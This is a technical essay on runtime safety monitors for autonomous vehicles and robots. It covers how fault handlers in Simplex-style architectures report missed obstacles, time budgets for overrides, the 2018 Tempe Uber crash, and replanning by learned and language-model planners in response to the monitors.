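When the comparison shows that the detector has missed a stopped vehicle, other software must choose between braking, sending a message and doing nothing. In *Synergistic Redundancy*, *fault handlers* in the safety layer decide which faults stop the car and which only produce a report. A report's usefulness then depends on what it contains, whether a channel carries it to the right module, and how much time is left when it arrives.

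### The four duties of a fault handler

Bansal and colleagues require the fault handlers to do four things:

1. **Watch the safety layer's own validity constraints.** If fog shortens the LiDAR's range, for example, a handler must either restore the guarantee or deal with its loss.
2. **Compare outputs.** For each function that the safety layer guards, a handler checks the mission layer's result against the safety layer's.
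3. **Judge criticality.** Each fault that a handler can detect needs a rule for deciding how serious it is.
4. **Respond.** Only verifiable software may carry out the response to a critical fault. The response to a lesser fault may also use the neural networks in the mission layer.

For missed obstacles, these duties lead to four responses.

| Finding | Response | Which layer carries it out |
|---|---|---|
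| The air is less clear, but the guarantee would hold at a lower speed | Limit the speed | Safety layer |
| The detector missed an obstacle, and the fault is critical | Emergency brake, with a fault report | Safety layer |
| The detector missed an obstacle, and the fault is not critical | Fault report only | Mission layer, if it uses the report |
| The air is too thick for a speed limit to help, and the handlers have found no missed obstacle | Request a safe stop, such as pulling over | Mission layer |

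The safe stop is the weakest of the four. Pulling over requires lane detection and planning, which the safety layer lacks, so it uses the mission layer's. The design allows this as long as the handlers have detected no fault in the mission layer. But the smoke or fog that prompts the request also disables the comparison, so the lack of a detected fault is then weak evidence that the mission layer is working. Bansal and colleagues argue that emergency braking would be too extreme when nothing is known to be in the way. That is reasonable, but the proof does not cover the safe stop used instead.

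In *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing*, Bansal, Zhao and colleagues (2023) adapted the handlers to a landing air taxi. If the detector has missed an obstacle that poses a collision risk, the aircraft halts and hovers. If the low-level controller is heading for a hazardous state, the safety layer's controller takes over but keeps following the mission layer's trajectory. Otherwise there is no override. The published decision procedure returns one of these three outcomes and has no step that informs the detector. Reporting is easy to leave out of such a design because the safety guarantee does not depend on it.

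### When a missed obstacle is critical

A missed obstacle is critical if the car and the obstacle could be in the same place within the time the car needs to stop. To test this, the handler computes an *existence region* for each, which contains every position the car or obstacle could have reached by a given moment, and checks whether the regions overlap.

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s and can brake at 7.5 m/s², so it needs two seconds to stop. The detector has missed four things:

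- A vehicle standing 14 m ahead in the car's lane is critical, since the car needs 15 m to stop.
- A vehicle standing 40 m ahead is not critical yet, because the car would cover only 30 m in two seconds even without braking.
- A pedestrian 12 m ahead and 2 m to the side of the car's path is critical. At 2 m/s, the pedestrian could step into the path within a second.
- A pedestrian 5 m to the side is not critical, because two seconds is too short to reach the path at that pace.

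The vehicle 40 m ahead becomes critical as the car approaches. If the LiDAR algorithm detects it at that distance, the detector can receive a report before the car brakes. Whether the pedestrians are critical depends heavily on their assumed speeds. Someone who might run at 5 m/s would be critical from either position, but a car that allowed for this would brake for many people who never leave the pavement. Bansal and colleagues accept any deterministic, worst-case model of risk, so the designer has to settle this trade-off.

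### Four kinds of message

A safety monitor can report quite different things, which concern different modules. Bansal and colleagues do not define a message format, so the fields in this table are inferred from what each receiver would need to act.

| Message | Who can act on it | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| Something was missed in this region | Detector, or planner as a stopgap | Time of the scan, position and size of the region, severity, an identifier for the obstacle |
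| This action breaks this constraint | Planner | The action, the violated constraint in a form the planner accepts, a deadline for the reply |
| This output is doubtful | Modules that use the output | The output, its time, a confidence value, the test that it failed |
| The monitor's own guarantee no longer holds | Speed control and route planning | The violated constraint, when the violation began, the range or speed that the guarantee still covers |

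When a report identifies a region the detector missed, the detector can process that region first or spend more computation on it. The detector needs the time of the scan to find the matching camera image, and the severity to rank the region against others. The safety layer cannot supply the object's class. The report also needs an identifier to link repeated reports of the same fault, because the safety layer compares its scan with the detector's output at every update. At ten scans a second, a vehicle missed for two seconds produces at least twenty reports.

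The safety layer can also help before any fault occurs. Its algorithm is fast enough to send the detector a list of occupied regions, ranked by collision risk, while the detector is still working. This addresses what Bansal and colleagues call priority inversion, in which a network processes harmless parts of an image before an urgent object. They keep the safety layer separate instead of building this shortcut into the detector because an unverified program that picks regions may leave out the one that contains the stopped vehicle. With a separate safety layer, such an omission may delay the car but does not make it unsafe.

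In *Synergistic Simplex*, the safety layer reports a violated constraint by translating it into the planner's input format and requesting a new action. Some learned components can't accept a constraint, even though the safety layer can read their outputs. Bansal and colleagues used TransFuser++, a single network that maps camera and LiDAR data to driving commands. It exposes its object detections and lane estimates but has no input for constraints, so they had to test this kind of report on a different system with a separate planner.

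Novelty and confidence tests produce messages that flag **a doubtful output**. Such a message does little to help the network that made the output, because a low score doesn't indicate the right answer. Downstream modules can use it, for instance by relying on another sensor or leaving more room. The monitor on the underwater vehicle withheld doubtful diagnoses without trying to correct the network.

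A **lost-guarantee** message is about the monitor, so the detector has nothing to correct. The car should slow down or stop, and every module that recently received a fault report should treat that report with suspicion. In a related message, the air taxi's control module continuously estimates how hard the aircraft can brake and broadcasts any change, so that the speed limit follows present conditions instead of a fixed worst case. *Explanation of System Health Monitoring* (2021), from AUTOSAR, an industry partnership that standardises vehicle software, defines a similar *health indicator*, which rates the system's current performance against its safety requirements.

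### What existing vehicle software reports

Driving software already carries a lot of fault information, but little of it is meant for a neural network. Most of it travels by *publish–subscribe* messaging, in which a module publishes messages on a named topic and any module that subscribes to the topic receives them. Apollo connects its perception, planning and control modules this way, so adding a topic for fault reports is easy compared with writing a detector that does something useful with the reports.

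#### Apollo's Monitor and Guardian

Apollo's own fault handling consists of two modules, Monitor and Guardian. Monitor checks whether the hardware and the other modules are working, including whether their data arrive intact and often enough. It passes the results to a display for the driver and sends an alert to Guardian if something fails. Guardian sits between the controller and the vehicle and normally lets commands through unchanged, but after an alert it blocks them and stops the car. The documentation for version 3.0 describes a slow stop if the ultrasonic sensors work and detect no obstacle, and a hard stop if they do not respond.

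*Guardian 安全守护模块*, a set of Chinese-language notes on Guardian's source code, reports that Guardian runs every 10 ms. It enters safety mode when Monitor requests this, or when it has received no status message from Monitor for 2.5 seconds. It then closes the throttle, centres the steering and applies 25% braking, or 50% in an emergency. In the version the notes describe, temporary code makes Guardian ignore the ultrasonic sensors, so only an explicit request from Monitor triggers 50% braking.

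Monitor's checks would not detect the missed vehicle, because a detector passes them all if it publishes its list on time and in the right format, even if the vehicle is not on the list. If Monitor finds a failure, the alert goes to Guardian and the driver, not to the detector.

#### ROS diagnostics

The Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used collection of software for building robots, has a standard topic called /diagnostics. *When should I use diagnostic_aggregator?*, a guide on the ROS question-and-answer site, recommends that every device driver publish its hardware status there. ROS's *diagnostic_aggregator* groups these messages, for example by the hardware's location on the robot, so people can see which part is causing trouble.

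A sample message in *System Monitor for Autoware* concerns the small battery on a computer's motherboard. It contains the name of the check, the message "Warning", a hardware identifier and a list of labelled values, in this case "Low Battery". A safety layer could send the time and position of a missed obstacle as labelled values, but a detector could use them only if its developers had agreed on the labels and written code to read them.

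#### Autoware's emergency handling

Autoware, an open-source driving system that runs on ROS, arranges diagnostics in a dependency graph. In one example, a camera error puts perception into error, which puts autonomous driving into error. A handler then selects a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, which ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) defines as an automated fallback to a condition of minimal risk.

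According to Autoware's *fail safe*, a comfortable stop can turn into an emergency stop but not the other way around. Pulling over is also possible, but it is switched off in the standard launch configuration, so a vehicle asked to make the safe stop in Bansal and colleagues' design would stop in the traffic lane. In a sample configuration in Autoware's *Tree tool*, the comfortable stop depends on obstacle detection, so losing that function rules out both the comfortable stop and normal driving.

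Autoware's *vehicle operation* describes an interface through which an external application, such as a monitor, can request a minimal risk manoeuvre when it detects a problem that Autoware cannot. A safety layer could use this interface to stop the car when the detector misses a vehicle, but the request sends no information back to the detector.

Guardian and Autoware's handler stop the car, and ROS diagnostics mainly serve engineers. *Synergistic Redundancy* proposes sending fault reports to the learned detector but does not test this. *Synergistic Simplex* sends them to a planner and tests this in simulation.

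### How much time a report has

ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, defines the *fault-tolerant time interval* as the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The system must detect the fault and finish reacting within this interval. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. Many missed detections fit better under ISO 21448, which covers functions that are inadequate even when they work as designed, but the same timing calculation applies to them.

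Take the car at 15 m/s again, approaching the 0.75 m obstacle that the safety layer is guaranteed to detect from 21.2 m. Subtracting the 0.1 m margin and the 15 m braking distance leaves 6.1 m, which the car covers in 406 ms. If the hazardous event is the moment at which braking can no longer prevent the collision, the interval is 406 ms. A plausible budget might be:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
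| Waiting for the next LiDAR scan | 100 ms |
| Obstacle detection in the safety layer | 38.4 ms |
| Fault handling | 9.8 ms |
| Passing the brake command through a gate like Guardian | 10 ms |
| Building up brake pressure | 150 ms |
| **Total** | **308.2 ms** |

The allowance for the brakes is an assumption. The figures for detection and fault handling are the worst cases from Bansal and colleagues' simulations, not proven limits. Running the layers on separate computers would add communication delays. The averages were much lower, at 7.3 ms for detection and 0.4 ms for fault handling. The mission layer's *segmentation* step, which finds objects in the sensor data, took 69.4 ms on average and 128.6 ms at worst. Combining the results from different sensors added 0.9 ms on average and 3.7 ms at worst.

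The budget leaves 98 ms to spare only if the safety layer does not wait for the detector. On average, the safety layer finishes about 63 ms before the detector. If it compares the lists immediately, it may report an obstacle as missed when the detector is about to register it. If it waits for the detector's result from the same scan, the worst-case total rises to about 402 ms and only 4 ms remain.

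The spare time also limits what the detector can do with a report before the brakes come on. Processing the image a second time would fit if it took the average 69.4 ms, but not if it took the worst-case time, and the planner would still need time to use the result. At 10 m/s, the spare time grows to 1.44 seconds. At the 17.71 m/s limit from the safe-speed formula, it shrinks to the 10 ms of delay that the formula assumed, so a report cannot prevent the override. The report can still shorten the override, because the safety layer stops braking once the detector registers the obstacle.

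Timeouts in existing software are slow by comparison. A vehicle at 15 m/s travels 37.5 m during Guardian's timeout of 2.5 seconds without a status message. Autoware's *mrm handler* triggers an emergency stop after 0.5 seconds without the message that lists the available driving modes, which is still longer than the 406 ms interval. Such timeouts can catch a crashed program on an open road, but they are too slow if the program crashes just as an obstacle comes into range.

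### Late, lost and false reports

Bansal and colleagues assume that messages between the layers are never lost and always carry fresh data. They treat timing as a separate problem, which other researchers have studied. If a message is lost or its data are stale, the consequences depend mostly on which way the message was travelling.

If a fault report is lost on its way to the detector, only a chance to correct the detector is lost, because the safety layer brakes regardless. A late report is less useful because the car has moved. If the car is travelling at 15 m/s, a stationary object 20 m ahead and 3 m to the side shifts from 8.5° to 11° off the car's heading in 0.3 seconds. A detector that searched the original direction could miss it again. If the report includes the time of the scan, the detector can correct for the car's motion.

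Delays in the other direction can cause the monitor to miss a fault. Suppose the detector detects a stopped vehicle but misses it in the next image. If the new list has not arrived, the safety layer compares its obstacles with the old list, which still includes the vehicle, and finds no fault. The handlers therefore need to check the age of each list and treat an outdated one as missing.

The brake command is the most urgent message. If it takes effect 100 ms after the interval in the example ends, the car hits the obstacle at about 4.6 m/s (16 km/h).

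A false report does more harm the more its receiver relies on it. If a dust cloud causes a false report, a detector that only rechecks the region wastes some computation and can still classify the lane as empty. A planner that adds the reported box to its map may brake or swerve unnecessarily, and including the report in a training set passes the mistake on to later versions of the network. If the safety layer later detects that dust had invalidated its guarantee, it should send the time the violation began so that other modules can discard the reports made since then.

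### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV with an experimental driving system developed by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds from the system's records.

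| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the system registered | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | A vehicle, not in the SUV's path | Drove on |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | An unknown object, not moving | Drove on |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Drove on |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | A bicycle, not moving | Drove on |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | A bicycle travelling along the next lane | Drove on |
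| 1.5 | 43.8 | An unknown object, partly in the SUV's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | A bicycle in the SUV's path | Suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | A bicycle in the SUV's path | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, at 39 mph, and braked after it.

#### What kind of fault it was

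Bansal and colleagues cite this crash as a case in which mistakes about an object's class led to a fault in detecting its existence, but the NTSB's timeline does not fit that description well. The system had an object on record from 5.6 seconds before the impact but got its class and path wrong. Each time the class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that the woman was crossing the road. Its design also did not allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

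A safety layer that looks only for missed obstacles would therefore probably not have braked. The LiDAR algorithm would have detected an obstacle, the comparison would have matched it to an object on the mission layer's list, and the handlers would have reported nothing. The proof covers only stationary obstacles, so it would not have applied anyway.

The severity test would have been more useful if the system had applied it to every object. At 44.7 mph, with the system's braking limited to 7 m/s², the SUV needed about 2.9 seconds to stop. The woman reached its path within that time, so any test that allowed for her walking pace would have shown an overlap at least 2.9 seconds before the impact. Uber's system recognised the emergency 1.7 seconds later than that. The system should have sent the planner a message that continuing at this speed broke a constraint on stopping distance.

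#### What the system suppressed

Uber had introduced the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would cause violent and needless manoeuvres. During that second, the system was supposed to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over. The suppression works like the persistence rules that filter out brief sensor errors, and in this case the vehicle travelled about 19 m while it was active.

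Removing the suppression would not have been enough, because the system also limited the increase in braking to 5 m/s³. At that rate, the brakes take 1.4 seconds to go from zero to 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. If a collision was unavoidable within these limits, the system did not brake hard even to reduce the impact.

#### Who received a warning

The operator was the main safeguard in an emergency, but the system did not alert her until a second after the suppression began, 0.2 seconds before the impact. She had been looking down towards the centre console for about five of the last six seconds, and records show her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators as contributing factors.

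The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. Diagnostics like those in Apollo and ROS would presumably also have shown a healthy vehicle, because every component was running.

#### The second braking system

The Volvo's factory-installed collision warning and automatic braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives two reasons. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for deciding between two braking commands.

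Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before impact. The SUV avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably optimistic. They still suggest that a simpler, independent system could have prevented the crash or made it much less severe, even if it acted no earlier than about when Uber's system recognised the emergency.

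After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and kept Volvo's braking active, with rules for which system takes priority. It removed the suppression, allowed braking to increase faster, at up to 20 m/s³, and made the software keep an object's earlier positions when the object is reclassified. According to the NTSB, Uber said false alarms did not increase, although by then Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph.

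## Immediate correction: asking for a new action before taking over

A braking system like Volvo's can stop a car but cannot drive it around an obstacle and on to its destination. The safety layer of *Synergistic Redundancy* has the same limit. In *Synergistic Simplex*, the safety layer therefore requests a different action before it overrides the mission layer. This helps only if enough time is left and the mission layer can act on the request.

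### What a plain override costs

In the 2022 braking simulations described earlier, the car's task was to get past the stationary vehicle without hitting it. Bansal and colleagues ran each combination of eight speeds and ten distances ten times, which makes 800 runs for each of four setups. (The 2,400 runs mentioned earlier are those with the safety layer switched on.)

| Setup | What the two layers did |
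|---|---|
| Apollo alone | The safety layer was off |
| Mission crash | Apollo was unavailable from the start, so the safety layer braked at once |
| Injected fault | The fault handlers treated the vehicle as missed, so the safety layer braked when it detected the vehicle |
| No fault | Apollo drove while the safety layer monitored it |

A run could end in a collision, a safe stop or a safe pass. The researchers discarded runs in which the car became unstable and left the road, which happened mostly at high speeds.

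Below the limit of 17.71 m/s, the runs with the injected fault matched those with immediate braking. This comparison is more informative than a count of collisions, because braking cannot prevent all of them. At 15 m/s the car needs 15 m to stop, so it will hit a vehicle only 10 m ahead when the run begins. The test does not establish the limit precisely, because only three of the eight speeds were below it and the nearest speeds on either side were 15 and 20 m/s.

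Above the limit, some runs still ended in a safe stop, for reasons a designer cannot count on. Bansal and colleagues give three: the LiDAR sometimes detected the vehicle from beyond its guaranteed range, false alarms sometimes made the car brake early, and Apollo itself slowed the car when the vehicle was far enough away.

In both setups with a faulty mission layer, the car abandoned its task. The safety layer has no planner, so it can only hold the car in place until the mission layer recovers. A passenger would be safe but stuck behind a parked vehicle that a human driver would go around. With no fault injected, the combined system could still pass the parked vehicle.

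These runs tested only braking, not whether fault reports help the learned detector. The researchers injected the fault in the fault handlers, so the outcome did not depend on whether Apollo's detector could correct itself.

### Examining the missed region again

If a missed obstacle is not yet critical, the detector has time to process the reported region again at higher resolution, as Bansal and colleagues suggest.

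Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s and its detector has missed a vehicle 40 m ahead. The camera's image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60°, but the detector shrinks it to 640 pixels wide to save time. At that size, a vehicle 1.8 m wide is about 27 pixels wide in the image. If the detector crops the reported region from the original image instead, the vehicle is about 82 pixels wide. The car can travel for another 1.7 seconds, or 25 m, before it has to brake. That is enough time for a dozen more attempts, even if each takes as long as the worst case for Apollo's segmentation step.

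Sharper detail should help when the network missed the vehicle because it looked small or blurred. It is less likely to help when the vehicle fits none of the classes the network was trained on, since sharper detail would not make an overturned lorry match one of them. Other groups have shown that ranking image regions by urgency lets a network process the important ones sooner, but that does not show that ranking recovers missed objects.

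### Requesting a different action

The procedure in *Synergistic Simplex* goes to the planner instead of the detector. Write *a* for the action that the mission layer proposes and *C* for the safety layer's constraints. Bansal and colleagues set out these steps:

1. Check whether *a* satisfies *C*. If it does, carry it out.
2. If it does not, translate *C* into a form that the mission layer accepts as input.
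3. Request a new action, *â*, computed under those constraints.
4. Check whether *â* satisfies *C*. If it does, carry it out.
5. If it does not, override the mission layer with the safety layer's own action, *a*_safe.

For example, the detector might miss a van parked in the car's lane, and the planner might propose to keep the car at its current speed. The check fails because the path runs through the van. The safety layer sends the van's position to the planner as an occupied area, and the planner returns a lane change. If the new path clears the van, the car changes lanes. If it does not, or if the planner returns the old path, the car brakes.

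Perception Simplex, the earlier design that only overrides, is the special case in which the "new action" is always *a*_safe.

Unlike braking in the lane, changing lanes risks a collision with a car overtaking in the next lane. The LiDAR guarantee and the constraints derived from it cover stationary obstacles but not overtaking cars, so a lane change could pass the second check and still cause a collision. The mission layer has to detect the overtaking car, and it has just missed a parked van. Designers could reduce this risk by adding a check on moving traffic, but they would first need a verified way to detect that traffic.

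#### The theorem and its proof

Let *x* be the present state of the car and its surroundings, and let *S*(*x*) be the set of actions that satisfy the constraints in that state. Let Ver(*x*, *a*) be the program that performs the checks in steps 1 and 4. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- **Sound verification.** If Ver(*x*, *a*) accepts an action, the action is in *S*(*x*). The program may reject some safe actions, but it never accepts an unsafe one.
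- **Safe manoeuvrable states.** There is a set of states, which includes the starting state, in which the safety layer can always produce an *a*_safe that belongs to *S*(*x*) and leads to another state in the set.
- **Validity.** The safety layer's validity constraints hold, so the first two assumptions are true in the present state.

The theorem is that the procedure then always returns an action in *S*(*x*). To prove it, suppose that the procedure returned an action outside *S*(*x*). There are only three possibilities:

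- It returned the original action *a*. It does this only if Ver accepted *a*, and by the first assumption *a* is then in *S*(*x*), which is a contradiction.
- It returned the new action *â*. The same argument applies, because *â* had to pass the same check.
- It returned *a*_safe, which is in *S*(*x*) by the second assumption. This is again a contradiction.

The theorem requires no assumptions about the mission layer. It holds even if the layer's reply is nonsense, because a bad reply fails the second check. Designers can therefore put an unverified neural network in the loop.

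The theorem covers only a single decision, though, and a car makes many in a row. The second assumption ensures that *a*_safe leads to a state with another safe action available, but it does not ensure this for *a* or *â*. Suppose the only constraint is that the car must not hit anything in the next tenth of a second. A car travelling at 15 m/s, 16 m from a parked van, could hold its speed and satisfy this constraint. It would then be 14.5 m from the van and need 15 m to stop, so it would crash even though the proof is correct. To prevent this, the constraints must themselves require a recoverable action, as Sha's rule does.

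### How long the safety layer can wait

The proof also assumes that *x* stays fixed while the mission layer computes its reply. In reality the car keeps moving, and *a*_safe is available only while there is still time to brake.

Let *d* be the distance to the obstacle, *m* the safety margin, *v* the speed and *a* the deceleration. Let *L* be the time that the override itself needs for detection, fault handling and building up brake pressure. If the car holds its speed while it waits for a time *W*, it can still stop as long as

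vW + vL + v²/(2a) + m ≤ d,

so the deadline for the reply is

W = (d − m − v²/(2a))/v − L.

The override takes 308 ms under the earlier time budget. For the 0.75 m obstacle detected at 21.2 m, this leaves 98 ms for a reply at 15 m/s and 1.13 s at 10 m/s. The new action also has to pass its check within that time.

Designers who want to guarantee the mission layer a certain time to reply must lower the speed limit. With the same obstacle, braking and time budget, the limits are:

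| Time reserved for a new action | Maximum safe speed |
|---|---|
| None | 15.6 m/s |
| 0.1 s | 15.0 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 12.7 m/s |
| 1 s | 10.5 m/s |
| 2 s | 7.5 m/s |

(The first figure is below 17.71 m/s because that limit allowed only 10 ms for the whole override.)

The alternative is to reserve no time for a reply and use whatever time is left. This doesn't require the car to drive more slowly, but it will often have to brake before a reply arrives.

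A lane change also needs more room than a stop at ordinary speeds. Suppose the car must move 3 m sideways and can accelerate sideways at 3 m/s², first in one direction and then in the other. This takes 2√(3/3) = 2 seconds, during which a car at 15 m/s covers 30 m. Braking takes only 15 m, so the override can rely on the LiDAR's guarantee of detecting the vehicle from 21.2 m. A lane change at this speed is possible only if the LiDAR detects the vehicle from farther away, which it often will, or if the car slows down as it steers. This means a successful correction will usually depend on a detection that the proof does not cover.

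The published procedure has no deadline. If the mission layer crashes while computing its reply, the procedure waits at step 3 and never reaches the override. Sha's sorting example had a timer for exactly this case, and a similar repair would work here:

- Set the deadline from the formula above, and treat a missing reply as a failed check.
- Check the new action against the state in which it will take effect, not the state in which the planner received the request.
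- While waiting, carry out only actions that keep *a*_safe available until the deadline.

The three-case proof then applies to the state at the moment of decision. Without these additions, the theorem does not show that a system which waits for a reply is safe.

### Tests in CARLA and nuPlan

Bansal and colleagues tested the override in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car approached a stationary obstacle in its lane in clear daylight, with no other traffic. To imitate a network that has missed the obstacle completely, the researchers recorded the TransFuser++ network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with the obstacle present. With the network alone, the car hit the obstacle in all ten runs. It stopped in time in all ten runs with Perception Simplex, and in all ten with a partial version of *Synergistic Simplex*.

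None of the runs finished the route, which normally takes about ten seconds. This is not evidence against requesting a new action, because the test did not allow for one. TransFuser++ has no input for constraints, replayed commands are fixed in advance, and the researchers ended each run once the car had stopped.

They tested the request in nuPlan, a simulator whose planner can accept constraints from outside. The detector again missed an obstacle in the car's lane, and the safety layer sent the obstacle's position to the planner. The car finished the route in 29 of 39 runs, or 74%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 59% and 85%.

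Bansal and colleagues explain that the runs succeeded when the planner began a lane change before the car entered the zone where the safety layer brakes. This fits the calculation above, since a lane change must start earlier than a stop. The result also depends heavily on the planner, since a slower one would presumably have finished fewer runs with the same fault reports.

The nuPlan and CARLA tests also differed in simulator and driving software, so comparing their results (74% and 0%) does not measure the benefit of the request. A fairer test would run the nuPlan planner on the same 39 scenarios with the override alone. The paper does not report such a test or how long the planner took to reply. It does show that a planner can use a report from the safety layer to complete a journey, which the 2022 simulations could not show.

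### Confirming the braking limit in flight

The deadline for a reply also depends on how hard the vehicle can brake. A designer who assumes worst-case braking has to make the override start early, even when the brakes would work well. The landing air taxi of Bansal and colleagues avoids this by updating its braking limit in flight.

The aircraft's controller predicts its vertical speed and compares the prediction with the measured speed. The difference reveals forces that the model did not include, such as wind, extra weight or a weak engine. If *F* is the maximum thrust, *σ* the estimated disturbance, *m* the mass and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, the available deceleration is

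a = (F + σ)/m − g.

The safety layer keeps a list of recent estimates of braking power and uses the lowest. It therefore responds to a sudden loss of braking power at once, but to an improvement only after the low values have dropped off the list.

The fixed worst case was 1.34 m/s², which allowed for a 6 m/s wind, 10% extra mass and two failed engines. In a simulated landing with a 3 m/s wind, the estimate averaged 4.25 m/s². This higher value let the aircraft descend faster, so it landed from 100 m in 34.2% less time than with the fixed worst case. In further runs with an obstacle 50 m above the ground, the aircraft stopped before the obstacle with either the estimate or the fixed value.

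The better estimate can also give the mission layer more time. An aircraft descending at 5 m/s needs 9.3 m to stop at the worst-case deceleration, but only 2.9 m at 4.25 m/s², so at constant speed the safety layer can wait another 1.3 seconds before acting. The safety layer detects the obstacle well in advance but brakes only when the remaining distance approaches the stopping distance, so that the mission layer can still find a way around.

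Nobody has tested whether a mission layer would do so. The simulation had none, and the researchers assumed that a mission layer would have missed every obstacle the safety layer detected. If a real mission layer kept missing an obstacle in the landing path, the aircraft would hover until a person intervened.

Updating the limit also weakens the guarantee. If an engine fails while the aircraft is descending at its maximum safe speed, the limit drops immediately but the aircraft takes time to slow down. With a detection range of 20 m, for example, a fall in deceleration from 4.25 to 1.34 m/s² would lower the safe speed from about 13 to 7.3 m/s, and the aircraft would need over four seconds to slow to the new limit. An obstacle that came into range during that time might be too close to avoid. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge this gap and argue that a collision would require several unlikely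 events at once.

### Commands that are safe but cannot complete the mission

A planner may also propose a collision-free route that still fails, for example by missing a required stop or using up the fuel. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) checks high-level driving commands for this kind of fault before the car carries them out.

Their monitor stores the mission's required checkpoints, goal, restricted areas and remaining fuel budget. For each command, it predicts the next few steps and rejects the command if any of them is unsafe for the car or makes the mission impossible to complete. A fallback controller then slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

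Tsai and Hariri tested the monitor in a simple highway simulator, with faults such as a command to skip a checkpoint. Most tests used a rule-based planner, but a smaller set used a neural network trained by trial and error.

| Planner and monitor | Runs | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, no monitor | 108 | 44% |
| Rule-based, Simplex monitor for driving safety only | 108 | 44% |
| Rule-based, mission monitor | 108 | 73% |
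| Neural network, no monitor | 36 | 28% |
| Neural network, monitor for driving safety only | 36 | 25% |
| Neural network, mission monitor | 36 | 75% |

The monitors for driving safety detected none of the mission faults because they had no information about the mission. When the mission monitor predicted four steps ahead instead of one, the share of missions the car completed rose from 52% to 72%, and the fallback controller's interventions fell from about 17 per run to about five.

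In all 30 failed runs that Tsai and Hariri analysed, the fallback controller had acted but could not save the mission, and 24 also involved a driving safety failure. Only nine involved late or missing detection, so the monitor usually noticed the fault, but slowing down in the lane was not a good enough response, especially in dense traffic. A rejected command leads straight to the fallback controller, with no request for another command. Tsai and Hariri leave replanning to future work, so their results show that it is needed but not that it works.

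The response can also vary with the fault. In *GURU*, the rules engine may block an action, lower its rank, call a fallback or refer the decision to a person, depending on how serious the violated rule is.

#### Choosing from the model's own alternatives

When there is too little time to compute a new action, a system can choose another one that the model has already considered. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements, without changing the model itself. When an alarm flags the next action for review, a program reranks a few of the model's most likely actions by how likely the model was to choose each one, how safe it appears and whether the robot could still finish the task afterwards.

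They call an action a "safe dead end" if it passes the local safety check but leaves the model no safe way to complete the task. One episode that they selected illustrates the problem. A robot had to find an apple, and each unsafe event added to a cost. The unmodified model failed with a cost of 23. A method that considered only the safety of the next movement would have ranked best on safety alone, with a cost of 3, but it ended the episode early without the apple. The new ranking reached the apple with a cost of 11.

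Across six benchmark settings, the method lowered the average safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5%, while the success rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the unmodified model's. The wide range suggests that the benefit depends on the task. The method provides no guarantee like that of a Simplex system, because the robot carries out the model's original action if the alarm does not go off or if none of the alternatives passes the checks.

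### Reporting the violated rule in words

A language-model planner may have no formal input for constraints, but it can take a sentence describing what was wrong with its plan. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested such reports on simulated household tasks.

The language model writes a plan. A separate logic program then simulates the steps and checks them against formal safety rules. If the plan is safe, the robot may carry it out. If a fact is missing, the system asks the user. If a step breaks a rule, the program converts its proof into a short explanation that names the action, the rule and the facts that connect them. For a plan to microwave food in a metal pot, the explanation would be that metal in a running microwave causes sparks. The language model then writes a new plan, and the program checks it again.

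Wu and colleagues also tested a version in which the same program rejected unsafe plans without explaining why. Two other setups had no such program, and one of them gave the model all the rules in advance.

| Setup | Hazardous actions | Goals met | Safe tasks wrongly refused | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking program | 11.9% | 56.8% | 16.5% | 15.2 s |
| All rules given in advance | 0.9% | 70.5% | 21.4% | 15.5 s |
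| Rejection without explanation | 0% | 63.4% | 33.0% | 40.5 s |
| Rejection with explanation | 0% | 77.3% | 20.2% | 25.5 s |

The last two rows give the clearest evidence that the content of a fault report matters. Both versions used the same check and neither carried out a hazardous action, but adding the explanation raised the share of goals met by 14 percentage points. The model more often gave up on tasks it could have done safely when it didn't get the explanation. It needed an average of only 1.1 corrections when it did.

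The result does not carry over easily to a moving vehicle. Wu and colleagues supplied the logic program with scene descriptions that people had checked by hand. Their image-based system for producing such descriptions was 76% accurate and took 168 seconds per scene. The 25.5 seconds in the table is already about 260 times the 98 ms available to the car at 15 m/s. A household robot can refuse a task before starting it, but a moving car needs a fallback that works at speed. The rate of hazardous actions also did not fall to zero with every language model. With a weaker one, it fell from 11.0% to 1.3%, while the share of goals met rose from 32.0% to 47.6%.

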